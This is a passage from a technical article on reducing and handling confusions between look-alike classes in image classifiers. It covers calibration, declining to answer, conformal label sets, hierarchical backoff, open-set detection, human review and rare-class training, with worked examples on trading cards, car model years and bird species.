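A classifier can also be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for one class. Suppose the classifier that was right on 98% of each printing of the trading card assigns 98% confidence to every label. It is right on 9,800 of the dealer's 10,000 cards, so its calibration error is zero, yet its label "rare" is right only 20% of the time. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) ranks calibration of the top label as a weaker standard than calibration of each class. The stronger standard is hard to check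 for rare classes because they have few photographs.

### Does low confidence reveal a mistake?

Confidence should help catch confusions between look-alikes, since a near-tie between the top two logits means low confidence and a high chance of error. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) compared many ways of detecting a classifier's mistakes and found that plain softmax confidence did best overall. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tested the distance between an image's features and the typical features of the predicted class. This distance predicted errors less well than confidence did, and combining the two was worse than using confidence alone.

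A model's confidence is much less useful when the photograph doesn't show enough to identify its subject. For *RealBirdID* (2026), Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues collected 3,253 photographs of birds that iNaturalist volunteers could identify only to genus. Some photographs were poor or taken from an angle that hid a detail, and for others only the bird's song would have identified the species. The researchers tested whether models were less certain about these than about 31,885 photographs with an agreed species. The 16 models scored between 39.2% and 53.2%, and only one scored above the 50% expected from guessing.

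On the answerable photographs, a model's confidence gave some indication of whether its answer was right. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, named the right species in 10.4% of them. If it had declined to give its least confident answers, its accuracy on the rest would have averaged 21.5% across all possible rates of declining, so its less confident answers were wrong more often. But a sharp photograph of a bird that can be identified only by its song has no visible fault to lower a model's confidence, and neither does one of a coin whose mint mark has worn away.

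Vision-language models can also be confident without using the relevant part of the picture. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows six pictures that three models all described wrongly with over 99% confidence. Removing the relevant region didn't change their answers. *SIEVES* (2026) trains a second model to score whether the first one found the right region and whether that region supports its answer. Such a check could reject a sedan's model year if the first model chose it without locating the badge.

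### Declining to answer

Selective classification lets a model decline when it is unsure, usually so that a person can decide instead. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trace the idea to C. K. Chow, who published on it in 1957. Chow's rule compares the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of declining. If every mistake costs 1, declining costs d, and the most probable class has probability p, the classifier should decline when

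1 − p > d

When mistakes have different costs, declining is another option in the cost matrix. Suppose the card dealer can pay an expert $5 to look at a card, and the expert is always right. Let p now be the probability that the card is rare. The options compare as follows.

| Action | Expected cost | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Label the card "common" | $1,980 × p | below 0.25% |
| Ask the expert | $5 | between 0.25% and 92% |
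| Label the card "rare" | $60 × (1 − p) | above 92% |

The range is wide because the expert's $5 fee is small compared with the cost of either mistake. The classifier that was 98% accurate on both printings labelled 248 of 10,000 cards "rare", each with about a 20% chance of being rare. Sending all 248 to the expert costs $1,240. The one rare card it labelled "common" still costs $1,980, so the total is $3,220, compared with $13,920 without the expert.

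The range also includes cards whose mark the photograph doesn't show. They have a 0.5% chance of being rare, so labelling them "common" costs $9.90 on average. If 3,000 of the 10,000 photographs hide the mark, checking those cards costs $15,000 and saves 15 rare ones worth a total of $29,700 to the dealer. This works only if the expert examines the card itself, because a second look at the same photograph wouldn't reveal the mark.

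Developers often don't know how much harm mistakes will do to their users, so they publish a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of photographs the model classifies, and risk is its error rate on those photographs. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and normally lowers risk too. The curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold, and users can choose a point on it.

A curve for all photographs together can hide a group for which declining to answer makes things worse. Suppose the logit gap in favour of the right class follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier declines whenever the gap is smaller than 1 in either direction. The table uses invented average gaps for two groups.

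| Group | Average gap | Accuracy when answering everything | Share answered with the threshold | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 2 | 98% | 84% | 99.8% |
| Photographs with a misleading background | −0.5 | 31% | 38% | 18% |

In the second group, most of the gaps far from zero favour the wrong class, so removing the close calls discards a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

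Jones and colleagues observed this in a network that identified hair colour in photographs. As the network declined to classify more photographs, its accuracy fell further on the group where it was already least accurate. Results for the worst group were mixed on three other datasets, including Waterbirds, which pairs birds with land or water backgrounds. On the fifth dataset, a text task, declining half the time raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%.

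Those groups were mostly ones for which a shortcut fails rather than rare classes, but a low base rate also pushes a rare class's logit gap towards the wrong class. In the worn-card example, the gap in favour of the rare printing was 8s − 5.3, where s is the share of the mark's evidence that survives. With a 90% confidence threshold, the classifier declines to label rare cards that keep between 39% and 94% of the evidence. If less than 39% survives, it labels the card "common" with over 90% confidence, so the most worn of the $2,000 cards would never reach the expert. The dealer's cost-based range avoids this, because even a rare card with no visible mark gets a 0.5% probability of being rare, which is enough to send it to the expert.

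The choice of confidence score also affects which groups of photographs a model declines to classify. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) compared the gap between the two highest logits with the highest logit alone, setting thresholds to answer about 80% of photographs. Neither score was better on both collections. On Waterbirds, using the gap left the answer rate for the least-answered group 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate. Using the highest logit narrowed that difference to four to six points but raised overall errors by about two points. On NICO++, a collection of everyday objects in six settings, using the highest logit raised the error rate in the worst setting by five to seven points.

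Vision-language models can give a written refusal instead of an answer, but how often they do depends heavily on the prompt. Lawrence and colleagues wrote 15 versions of each instruction with the same meaning. For birds that could not be identified from the photo, they estimate that small changes in wording could move InternVL3's refusal rate between 3% and 23%. Qwen2.5-VL declined 15% of the time by default and 67% when the prompt told it to refuse if unsure, while Gemma 3 hardly ever declined. The reasons the models gave were also unreliable. They often cited picture quality when the problem was the angle, and almost never cited the need to hear the bird.

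### Answering with a set of labels

A classifier that can't tell two sedans apart can still output a set containing both labels. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the right label at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. It works with an already trained classifier and needs a separate collection of labelled photographs, called the calibration set.

For each calibration photograph, the software computes a score of 1 minus the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label. With 999 photographs and a target of 90%, it uses the 900th-lowest score as its threshold. If that score is 0.7, the set for a new photograph contains every label with a probability of at least 30%. For the sedan with probabilities of 55%, 45% and 0.1%, the set includes both model years but not the pickup.

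If the new photographs come from the same source as the calibration photographs, the label sets contain the right label at least 90% of the time on average. This guarantee doesn't extend to photographs from a different source, so a threshold calibrated on clean auction pictures may not hold for pictures of worn coins on a kitchen table.

The average can also hide poor coverage of rare classes. A program that answered "common" for every card would include the right printing 99.5% of the time and never include the rare one. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) reports a less extreme case in Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs with 1,081 species. All three methods below aim for 90% coverage on average.

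| Method | Average number of labels in a set | Species covered less than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| A separate threshold for each species | 780 | 0 |
| One threshold, adjusted for how common each species is | 2.57 | 180 |

Giving each species its own threshold protects the rare ones but makes the sets useless, partly because of how the threshold is calculated. With n calibration photographs of a species, the threshold is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With eight photographs, that is the ninth score, which doesn't exist, so the method has to include the species in every set. A species needs at least nine calibration photographs before the method can leave it out of a set. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) adds that thresholds based on few examples are noisy, which often makes the sets too large.

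The adjusted method, from Ding and colleagues, divides each label's probability by that label's base rate before applying the threshold. When a card's mark is hidden, the probabilities of the two printings, 99.5% and 0.5%, equal their base rates, so both ratios are 1 and the set includes both printings or neither. Ding and colleagues prove that, if the probabilities are accurate, this method gives the best possible average coverage across classes for a given set size. It can still cover individual classes badly, as it did for 180 species here.

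They also tried a weighted average of the common threshold and each species' own. With 99% of the weight on the species' own threshold, the average set shrank from 780 labels to 7.6. The guaranteed coverage fell from 90% to 80%, but the measured coverage stayed close to 90%. In another version, extra weight on 33 at-risk species raised their coverage and made the sets only slightly larger. A card dealer could give extra weight to the most valuable printings.

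*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) uses the classifier's weights for each class to estimate a threshold for classes that have no calibration photographs. The method sometimes failed on long-tailed collections, where the classes that most need it also have few training photographs.

Even when a set is correct, someone still has to choose from it. For doubtful scans, PeekaScan's *Pokémon Card Scanner*, a free price-checking page, has the message "We couldn't confidently identify this card" and a request for the user to pick the right one. A list like this can alert a seller to a second printing only if the seller can find the mark that distinguishes the two.

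### Backing off to a coarser label

The classifier can also give a less specific answer. In *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024) arrange the classes in a tree and add up the probabilities below each branch. Their method starts at the most probable class and climbs until it reaches a branch whose total probability meets a threshold. For the sedan with 55% on 2011 and 45% on 2012, a 90% threshold gives the answer "this sedan, 2011 or 2012", with a probability of 99.9%.

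They measured performance by the area under a risk-coverage curve, where a smaller area is better. Compared with declining outright, climbing reduced the area by 15% on average for 1,115 ImageNet networks and by 24% on average for six networks trained on iNaturalist species. They also give a way to choose the threshold for a target accuracy. When the target was 95%, average accuracy on new pictures was within 0.02 percentage points of it. The experiments didn't include a fine-grained car collection such as Stanford Cars.

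Their version of coverage gives partial credit for a coarser answer:

coverage = 1 − log(number of classes under the branch) / log(number of all classes)

With 196 car classes, an answer that covers two model years keeps 87% of the coverage. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to know which model is parked outside. For the dealer, "one of the two printings" leaves the price anywhere between $20 and $2,000, so it's no more useful than declining to answer. Backing off helps most when the user's decision depends on the broader class. For example, answering "*Amanita*" instead of choosing between two species in the genus could keep someone from eating a death cap, if they know the genus contains deadly species.

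Vision-language models often get the broader group right when they get the species wrong. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) tested models small enough to run on field devices. They named the right species 37% to 44% of the time, but the right order, a much broader group, 77% to 80% of the time. Accuracy on one species of deer was only 3.1% because the models confused it with a close relative. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to give a more general label if it isn't confident of the specific one, and "None" if it can't give a correct label.

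When the small models could answer freely, 6% to 10% of their answers looked like proper scientific names but matched no real species. Software can catch these by looking up each name in a list of known species. It could also check a card's name and set against a catalogue, though this would miss a wrong answer that names a real printing.

### Objects on no list

A classifier trained on cars up to 2012 has no correct label for a 2013 model. Open-set recognition means detecting that an object belongs to none of the known classes. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) built a test for this, the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which includes CUB birds, Stanford Cars and FGVC-Aircraft. They trained networks on about half the classes in each and used the rest as unknowns. They sorted the unknown classes into easy and hard groups by how many visible attributes, such as bill shape,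 they shared with a known class.

One method flags a picture as unknown if its highest logit is low. Softmax probabilities are less suitable because they depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose a familiar sedan gets logits of 6, 3 and 0 for three classes, and an unfamiliar one gets 4, 1 and −2. Their softmax probabilities are identical, but the unfamiliar car's highest logit is lower.

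The researchers report the chance that a random picture from a known class gets a higher score than a random picture from an unknown one. Guessing would give 50%. For birds, the chance was 88.3% with easy unknowns and 79.3% with hard ones, and for aircraft it was 90.7% and 82.3%. On a second measure, which also requires the known pictures to get the right label, the result for cars fell from 92.2% with easy unknowns to 81.1% with hard ones.

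A figure of 79.3% can still mean many false alarms. If the scores of known and unknown birds follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90% of the hard unknowns also flags about 55% of the known birds.

More complicated methods have added little. Vaze and colleagues found hardly any difference between their simple score and the best earlier method once both used good training. *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation* (2024) improved on the simple score by one to two points. Improving the classifier itself helped more. On the older and easier tests, a network's accuracy on known classes correlated at 0.95 with its ability to detect unknown ones.

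*CUBE* (2026) presents a method for detecting unknown insect species, which often look normal because they share their wing shape and colours with known ones. The method trains on extra species that stand in for unknowns, each resembling only a few of the known species. It beat earlier methods on a collection of Central American insects.

Deciding what counts as unknown is harder for a vision-language model, because its training data covers so much. According to *TerraIncognita* (2025), such models still behave as if the list of classes were closed, because people test them with a limited set of names. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 vision-language models on 560 concepts. Newer models weren't always better at recognising them, and models that improved overall didn't improve in every category.

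A counterfeit is an unlisted class designed to resemble a listed one, so it should be harder to detect than anything in these tests. A sharp photograph of a good fake may well get a higher logit for the genuine card than a worn genuine card does. A threshold on the highest logit would then flag the worn card and pass the fake. If examples of a known fake exist, a developer can add it as its own class, but detecting a new fake still requires evidence from outside the photograph, such as a coin's weight.

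### Finding confused pairs before release

All the methods so far work on one photograph at a time, but developers can also look for pairs of classes that a classifier tends to confuse, and send every photograph with either label to a person. They can start with the confusion matrix. The classifier in *ShiftGuard* had ten classes, and its two largest confusions were dogs labelled "cat" (67 images) and cats labelled "dog" (66).

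With more classes, this becomes harder. A list of 196 cars contains 19,110 pairs, and each class in Stanford Cars has only about 41 test photographs. If a classifier mistakes one car for a particular look-alike 2% of the time, there is a 44% chance that the confusion never appears in 41 photographs:

0.98^41 = 0.44

An empty cell in a confusion matrix is weak evidence that the classifier won't confuse two cars. Measures that use the classifier's probabilities instead of its final labels, such as pairwise class confusion, can reveal a pair that is easy to confuse before the classifier makes an error.

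Developers can also list likely confusions without waiting for mistakes. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) describes a manual review of all 1,000 ImageNet classes that sorted those an untrained person could confuse into 161 groups, averaging 6.7 classes each. Confusions within these groups accounted for up to 88% of the errors on living things and up to 50% of those on man-made objects. Vaze and colleagues' comparison of attributes could serve the same purpose. For cards, a catalogue search for printings with the same name and illustration would find most of the dangerous pairs.

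Developers should next photograph more examples of each suspicious pair, ideally about 300 per class, the number needed under the rule of three to show an error rate below 1%. They should choose the photographs by class, not by whether the model fails on them, to avoid the many wrong labels found in ImageNet-Hard.

Since nobody can test every pair this thoroughly, it makes sense to begin with the most expensive ones:

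expected loss per object = (base rate of the true class) × (share that gets the wrong label) × (cost of that mistake)

For the dealer's classifier, this is about $1.19 for common cards labelled "rare" and $0.20 for rare cards labelled "common". Common cards labelled "rare" therefore deserve attention first, even though each of those mistakes costs less.

A targeted test can also check why the classifier gives the right answer. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* removes the relevant region of the image and measures whether the model's answer changes. A developer could similarly cover the badge in a set of sedan photographs. If the classifier still labels the cars correctly with high confidence, it is probably relying on a shortcut.

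### Human review and independent evidence

Referral saves money only if the reviewer catches the mistakes. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 60 people who were not bird experts. Each person saw 30 photographs from CUB, labelled by a classifier, and had to accept or reject each label. Half of the labels in the experiment were wrong.

One group also saw five example photographs of the predicted species. The other saw one of each of the five species the classifier rated most probable.

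| Examples shown | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels accepted | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted species only | 22.3% | 91.0% | 54.6% |
| Five most probable species | 49.3% | 79.8% | 64.6% |

People who saw examples of only the predicted species accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong labels. This is understandable because the examples resemble the bird in the photograph, and a non-expert may not know that a similar species exists. Showing the alternatives more than doubled the share of mistakes people caught, but they still missed half of the mistakes and rejected more of the correct labels.

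The overall figures depend on the experiment's even mix of right and wrong labels. In normal use, the classifier was right 88.6% of the time. If people behaved the same way at that accuracy, those who saw only the predicted species would make the right decision about 83% of the time, and those who saw five species about 76%. Both rates are lower than the 88.6% they would get by accepting every label.

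Review could still be worthwhile if a rejection only leads to another check. Among 1,000 labels, people who saw five species would stop about 56 of the 114 wrong ones, but they would also question 179 right ones. The extra checks would be justified for a death cap, but probably not for a bird list. Sending reviewers only the doubtful photographs would also bring the mix of right and wrong labels closer to the one in the experiment.

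Experts may do better than Nguyen and colleagues' volunteers, but even a small tendency to defer can be expensive. Suppose the dealer's $5 expert wrongly passes one in ten rare cards as common. The dealer would then lose about five of the 49 rare cards that the classifier sends for checking, or $9,700. That would cancel most of the $10,700 saving (from $13,920 to $3,220).

Reviewers can be made less likely to defer to the classifier by having them give their own answer before they see its answer. An officer could type in the plate from the photograph, and software could then compare it with the alert. The experiment on birds didn't test this method, but the volunteers tended to accept the suggestion they were shown, and reviewers who answer first wouldn't have one to accept.

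A second check is most valuable when its mistakes have different causes from the classifier's. The dealer's label "rare" was right for 49 cards and wrong for 199. Suppose a second check is also right on 98% of each printing and makes its mistakes independently. It multiplies the odds that the card is rare by 0.98/0.02, or 49:

49/199 × 49 = 12.1

When both checks give the label "rare", the card is rare about 92% of the time, up from 20%. Running a second network on the same photograph would add much less, because networks tend to misclassify the same pictures, such as those where glare hides the mark.

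Independent evidence can come from the object, its history or its location. In North America, the tenth character of a car's identification number gives the model year, so it can distinguish a 2011 sedan from a 2012 one even if the badge is missing or has been changed. The San Diego police could have ruled out their suspects' car by checking when and where the photograph was taken. A serial number is weaker evidence that an object is genuine, because a counterfeiter can copy a real one.

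Lawrence and colleagues used range maps to limit the possible species when models identified birds. This raised the average of a score that rewards both correct and specific answers from 57.2 to 88.1. But the models' ability to tell answerable photographs from unanswerable ones hardly improved on average, and for the vision-language models it got worse. When two look-alike species live in the same place, both remain possible, and a person still has to notice that they can't be told apart from the photograph.

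## What makes the confusions rarer?

A classifier may confuse a 2011 sedan with a 2012 one because the badge is blurred in its input, because it never learned to use the badge, because it trained on too few 2012 sedans, or because the photograph doesn't show the badge. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, a sharper image helps only if the classifier has learned to use the badge, and more training can't make up for a photograph that leaves the badge out.

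### Seeing the detail

The simplest way to preserve small details is to give the network a larger picture, but this takes much more computation. Doubling the picture's width and height gives a vision transformer four times as many patches, and the step that compares every patch with every other takes 16 times as much arithmetic. For the small network that Kriuk and Sobhy tested, going from 224 to 448 pixels took about five times as much computation in total and removed between 9% and 24% of the errors. A 336-pixel picture was sometimes a better compromise. On Stanford Cars, it gave 94.1% accuracy with half the computation needed to reach 94.2% at 448 pixels.

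Cutting an ordinary picture into overlapping patches is not a reliable way to reduce these confusions. *Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that sampling patches more densely lowered the accuracy of most of the pretrained networks tested.

Another option is to enlarge only the parts that matter. Kriuk and Sobhy's zooming network first looks at a 224-pixel picture, then sharpens the quarter of it with the highest attention scores. This used 56% of the computation needed for a full 448-pixel picture. On four of the five collections, they found no difference in accuracy between the zooming network and a 448-pixel network trained the same way. On aircraft, the zooming network was half a point worse. Skipping the second look for the fifth of the photographs the network was most confident about didn't change its average accuracy.

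Zooming in can help only a little when the close-ups come from a picture 448 pixels wide, in which the sedan's badge shrinks from 40 pixels to about 11. *PPS* (2025) describes a network that also uses a small picture to choose where to look, but cuts its close-ups from the high-resolution original, where the badge keeps all 40 pixels. Enlarged tiles helped the vision-language models in Vohra and Xu's test for the same reason. But the network can't detect a mark too small to show up in the small picture, so it has to learn where such marks usually are.

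Researchers tried to find the important parts long before vision transformers. Wei and colleagues describe early systems that trained a detector to find a bird's head and body, then classified those parts. These systems needed people to mark the parts on every training photograph, and since 2016 most researchers have preferred methods that need only class labels. RA-CNN, from 2017, zooms in several times, using each view to choose the next. TransFG, from 2021, uses a vision transformer's attention to select the most informative patches.

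Bilinear pooling, which became popular in 2015, avoids the search for parts. It takes two lists of features at each location in the picture, multiplies every feature in one list by every feature in the other, and adds up the products over all locations:

B_ij = sum over locations l of a_i(l) × b_j(l)

Suppose a_i responds to chrome and b_j to the digit 2. Their product is large only where both occur together, so B_ij detects a chrome "2" anywhere on the car. Averaging each feature separately would not distinguish that car from one with a chrome bumper and a 2 on its number plate. The drawback is that two lists of 512 features produce 262,144 products.

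### How much came from better networks?

Most of these methods add a module to a backbone, the main network that turns pixels into features. Researchers usually use a backbone that someone else has already trained. Newer backbones are better, so it is easy to credit a module with progress that came from the backbone. In Wei and colleagues' survey, a part-based method called SPDA-CNN scored 81.0% on the CUB bird dataset with one backbone and 85.1% with a newer one.

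The table compares two specialised methods with the plain vision transformer that Kriuk and Sobhy tested, which has no fine-grained module. All three used 448-pixel pictures.

| Network | CUB birds | Stanford Cars | FGVC-Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear CNN (2015) | 84.1% | 91.3% | 84.1% |
| API-Net (2020) | 90.0% | 95.3% | 93.9% |
| Plain vision transformer (2026) | 90.2% | 94.2% | 90.7% |

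A better backbone was enough to match five years of specialised methods on birds, but on aircraft the plain network still made about 50% more errors than API-Net, possibly because aircraft variants differ in a few small, fixed details that a backbone is unlikely to learn from general training.

Changes to training also help. When Kriuk and Sobhy trained a 448-pixel network to classify both the small and large versions of each picture, its accuracy on aircraft rose by 1.2 points. That is about half the gain from doubling the picture width, and it requires no extra computation after training.

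*A Large-Scale Study on the Accuracy vs Cost Trade-offs* (Rios, Surya and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, with over 2,000 experiments on nine backbones and 17 image collections. The experiments included a method called CAL, which trains a network's attention by comparing the network's predictions with those it would make if it attended to other regions. During training, CAL also crops and masks the regions that get the most attention. At test time, it normally classifies each photograph twice, once whole and once cropped.

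Rios and colleagues removed the crops at test time but kept the training. Networks then processed photographs up to nine times as fast, and accuracy fell by at most 9% in relative terms. They conclude that a network trained this way can achieve excellent accuracy without crops. That may well be true in most cases, but a 9% relative drop would take a network from 90% accuracy to about 82%, nearly doubling its errors. They report only the largest changes across four collections, so it's unclear how much accuracy a typical network loses.

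CAL raised relative accuracy by up to 54% over ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the network with that gain must have started below 65%. Modern backbones usually do much better than that on birds and aircraft, and the other two collections consist of soybean varieties that are extremely hard to tell apart. The largest gains therefore probably came from the soybeans or from an old backbone. Increasing the image size from 224 to 384 pixels raised accuracy by at most 26%, and sometimes lowered it when the backbone's weights stayed frozen.

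On this evidence, most of the progress on birds came from better backbones, and cropping at test time is the easiest part of the older methods to drop. Training models to focus on small regions still seems worthwhile for telling the closest look-alikes apart.

### Learning the difference

Standard training shows a network one photograph at a time and doesn't ask it to compare anything. In Zhuang, Wang and Qiao (2020), in *Learning Attentive Pairwise Interaction for Fine-Grained Classification*, the API-Net method trains on pairs instead. Given the feature lists x_1 and x_2 of two photographs, a small network combines them into a shared list x_m. Each photograph then gets a gate, a number between 0 and 1 for every feature:

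g_1 = sigmoid(x_m × x_1), g_2 = sigmoid(x_m × x_2)

The gates boost the features that distinguish this pair of photographs. The network classifies each photograph twice, once with its own gate and once with the other photograph's, and an extra loss term trains it to be more confident with the photograph's own gate. After training, developers can remove the module and use the backbone alone, so the method adds no computation when the classifier is in use.

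It raised accuracy on CUB birds from 85.4% to 88.6% with the same backbone, but the choice of pairs was crucial:

| Training pairs | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 85.4% |
| Least similar photographs of different species | 85.4% |
| Random | 86.4% |
| Most similar photographs of different species | 87.2% |
| Most similar photographs of different species and of the same species | 88.6% |

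The network learned nothing useful from comparing a tern with a pipit. Zhuang and colleagues searched for similar pairs within each batch, the group of photographs the network processes at once, which covered 30 of the 200 species. A species' look-alike therefore had about a 15% chance of being in the same batch. With 10 species per batch, that chance fell to 5% and accuracy fell to 83.5%, worse than with standard training. In a catalogue of 40,000 cards, two printings would almost never appear in the same batch by chance, so a developer would have to put known look-alikes together deliberately.

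Switching to a better backbone raised API-Net's score from 87.7% to 90.0%, a somewhat smaller gain than the one from training on well-chosen pairs.

Contrastive pretraining applies a similar idea to pictures and captions. CLIP and similar networks learn to give a picture features close to those of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in the batch. If s_ij is the similarity between picture i and caption j, and T is a small constant, then

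loss for picture i = −log { exp(s_ii / T) / [exp(s_i1 / T) + … + exp(s_iN / T)] }

Suppose the right caption scores 10 after division by T, a look-alike's caption 9.5 and a truck's caption 0. The look-alike's caption then has a probability of about 38% and the truck's about 0.003%, so the look-alike causes nearly all of the update to the network. If the other captions in the batch describe only trucks and sparrows, the loss is already close to zero and training does little to teach the network the badge. Captions from the web also rarely name the model year.

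Vision-language models often have suitable features but fail to connect them with names. Fine-tuning on class names helps, though fine-tuned general models still trailed purpose-built classifiers in Yu and colleagues' tests. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at classes it wasn't trained on.

Since 2025, several groups have tried reinforcement learning instead. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, a program gives each a reward r_i, typically for naming the right class, and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely. A common way to score each answer is

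advantage_i = (r_i − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If every answer in the group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. Reinforcement learning therefore can't teach a name that the model never produces by itself. *Visual-RFT* (2025) reports that this approach beat ordinary fine-tuning when training data was scarce, including on fine-grained classification. Its successor, *Visual-RFT++* (2026), extends the approach to models that use tools and reports large gains in finding objects from few examples, which is a different task from classification. *TaxonRL* (2026) adds rewards for intermediate reasoning steps.

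*Fine-R1* (He, Geng and Peng, 2026) gives the most detailed results. The researchers first trained the model on 404 worked examples in which a larger model describes the picture, lists likely classes, compares them and chooses one. They then used reinforcement learning, grouping each training photograph with another of the same class and one of the most similar other class. An extra term in the training objective rewards the model for responding differently to the photograph of the other class. The model saw four photographs per class, from 60% of the classes in six collections, including CUB, Stanford Cars and FGVC-Aircraft. The table shows the multiple-choice accuracy of a model with three billion weights.

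| Training | Classes it trained on | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 71.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.4% | 65.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, no written reasoning | 80.9% | 71.4% |
| Fine-R1 | 89.0% | 81.4% |

The version of Fine-R1 with seven billion weights improved from 80.2% to 88.7% overall. On the classes it had trained on, it gained 20 points on birds, eight on aircraft and three on cars. SigLIP, a network that matches pictures with class names, still did better on cars, scoring 96.0% to Fine-R1's 94.0%.

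A linear probe on the smaller model's features scored 84.3% before training and 85.0% after. The model had evidently learned to use features it already had, as Zhang and colleagues' earlier results suggested. Telling the untrained model to think step by step raised its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

The photographs of similar and matching classes added only about 1.5 points on a separate test with free-text answers, after the worked examples had raised the score by 13.3 points and standard reinforcement learning by another 1.6. That score measures how close the model's wording is to the right name, so an answer of "2012 sedan" would probably get most of the credit when the car is a 2011.

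### Learning rare classes

Developers can make scarce photographs count for more. Resampling shows them to the network more often. Logit adjustment, which Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, developed for neural networks, adds a term to each class's logit during training:

adjusted logit of class y = z_y + τ log π_y

Here z_y is the network's own logit, π_y is the class's share of the training photographs and τ sets the strength, usually 1. The logarithm of a small share is a large negative number, so adding τ log π_y during training lowers a rare class's score. The network has to learn a higher z_y to get a low loss on that class's photographs. In use, the developer leaves the extra term out and the rare class keeps its higher logit. Subtracting τ log π_y from each logit of an already trained network has nearly the same effect.

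The earlier pair of look-alikes had 300 and 30 training photographs. A standard classifier labels an object from this pair "rare" only when the visible evidence exceeds a logit gap of 2.3, and full adjustment lowers that threshold to zero. The table shows the results for 1,000 common objects and 100 rare ones, assuming the evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, centred on +2 for rare objects and −2 for common ones.

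| τ | Common objects mislabelled | Rare objects mislabelled | All errors | Average accuracy across classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 56 | 72 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 58 | 34 | 92 | 80% |
| 1 | 159 | 16 | 175 | 84% |

Full adjustment corrects the labels of 40 rare objects but mislabels 143 common ones. The share of "rare" labels that are correct also falls from about three-quarters to about a third.

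The same trade-off appears in real image collections. In *SciLT*, Chen and Su (2026) fine-tuned a network on photographs of skin disease. Logit adjustment raised average accuracy across classes from 62.2% to 72.4% but lowered overall accuracy from 79.9% to 71.1%. On chest X-rays, the class average rose from 11.1% to 20.8%, while overall accuracy fell from 39.7% to 19.7%. On blood cells, which the network could already tell apart, both figures changed by less than one percentage point. When classes are well separated, few images lie between the old threshold and the new one.

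On the 2018 iNaturalist collection, Menon and colleagues reduced the average error across classes from 38.7% to 33.6% by correcting for class frequency. A larger backbone without this correction reached 35.9%, and combining the two with longer training reached 30.1%. In this case, the correction helped more than the larger network, and the two gains largely added up.

Resampling also trades accuracy on common classes for accuracy on rare ones. *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2025) lists two rebalancing methods on the same collection. One scored 69.0% on the common species and 63.2% on the rare ones, and the other scored 65.0% and 65.5%. Using resampling and logit adjustment together corrects for the same imbalance twice. In *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023), accuracy on common classes fell from 62.4% with logit adjustment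 alone to 48.7% with both, while accuracy on rare classes rose from 26.1% to 31.4%.

Full adjustment treats all classes as equally common, which isn't true of the objects most people photograph. If a developer knows the base rates in use, a better rule is

logit in use = z_y − log(share in training) + log(base rate in use)

where z_y comes from standard training. For the card dealer, whose rare printing makes up one card in 200, the right shift may be in the opposite direction. A classifier trained on equal numbers of both printings needs the rare one's logit lowered by 5.3 relative to the common one's. The dealer's costs then determine where to set the threshold.

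These formulas assume that a class looks the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) calls this doubtful for rare classes, since a handful of photographs can't represent how varied new ones will be. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) applied logit adjustment to a collection with 6,472 photographs of the most common species and five of the rarest. Full adjustment shifts the gap between the scores of those two species by 7.2, but it adds no information about what the rare snake looks like.

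*Long-tailed Species Recognition in the NACTI Wildlife Dataset* (2025) shows the limits of such corrections. It describes a wildlife camera classifier that used them and reached 99.4% overall accuracy. On a separate test designed to reduce bias, the classifier got all 63 pictures of horses wrong, labeling 28 of them as domestic cows and 19 as red deer.

Synthetic images could supply the missing examples, but only if they correctly show the detail that tells the objects apart. An image generator trained on few pictures of a printing will tend to draw a more common one instead. In Yu and colleagues' test, models often drew aircraft without the features that define their type, and training on such pictures would be like training on wrong labels.

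Editing real photographs gives more control. A developer who has one good scan of the rare card's mark can paste it onto hundreds of photographs of the common card, matching the angle and light. The classifier could then learn a new shortcut, because a faint edge around the pasted patch would identify the rare class perfectly. Pasting the common version of the patch back onto the common cards in the same way removes that clue. The test set should still consist of real photographs, because edited ones don't show how the rare card ages or how its owners photograph it.

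### Fixing the training data

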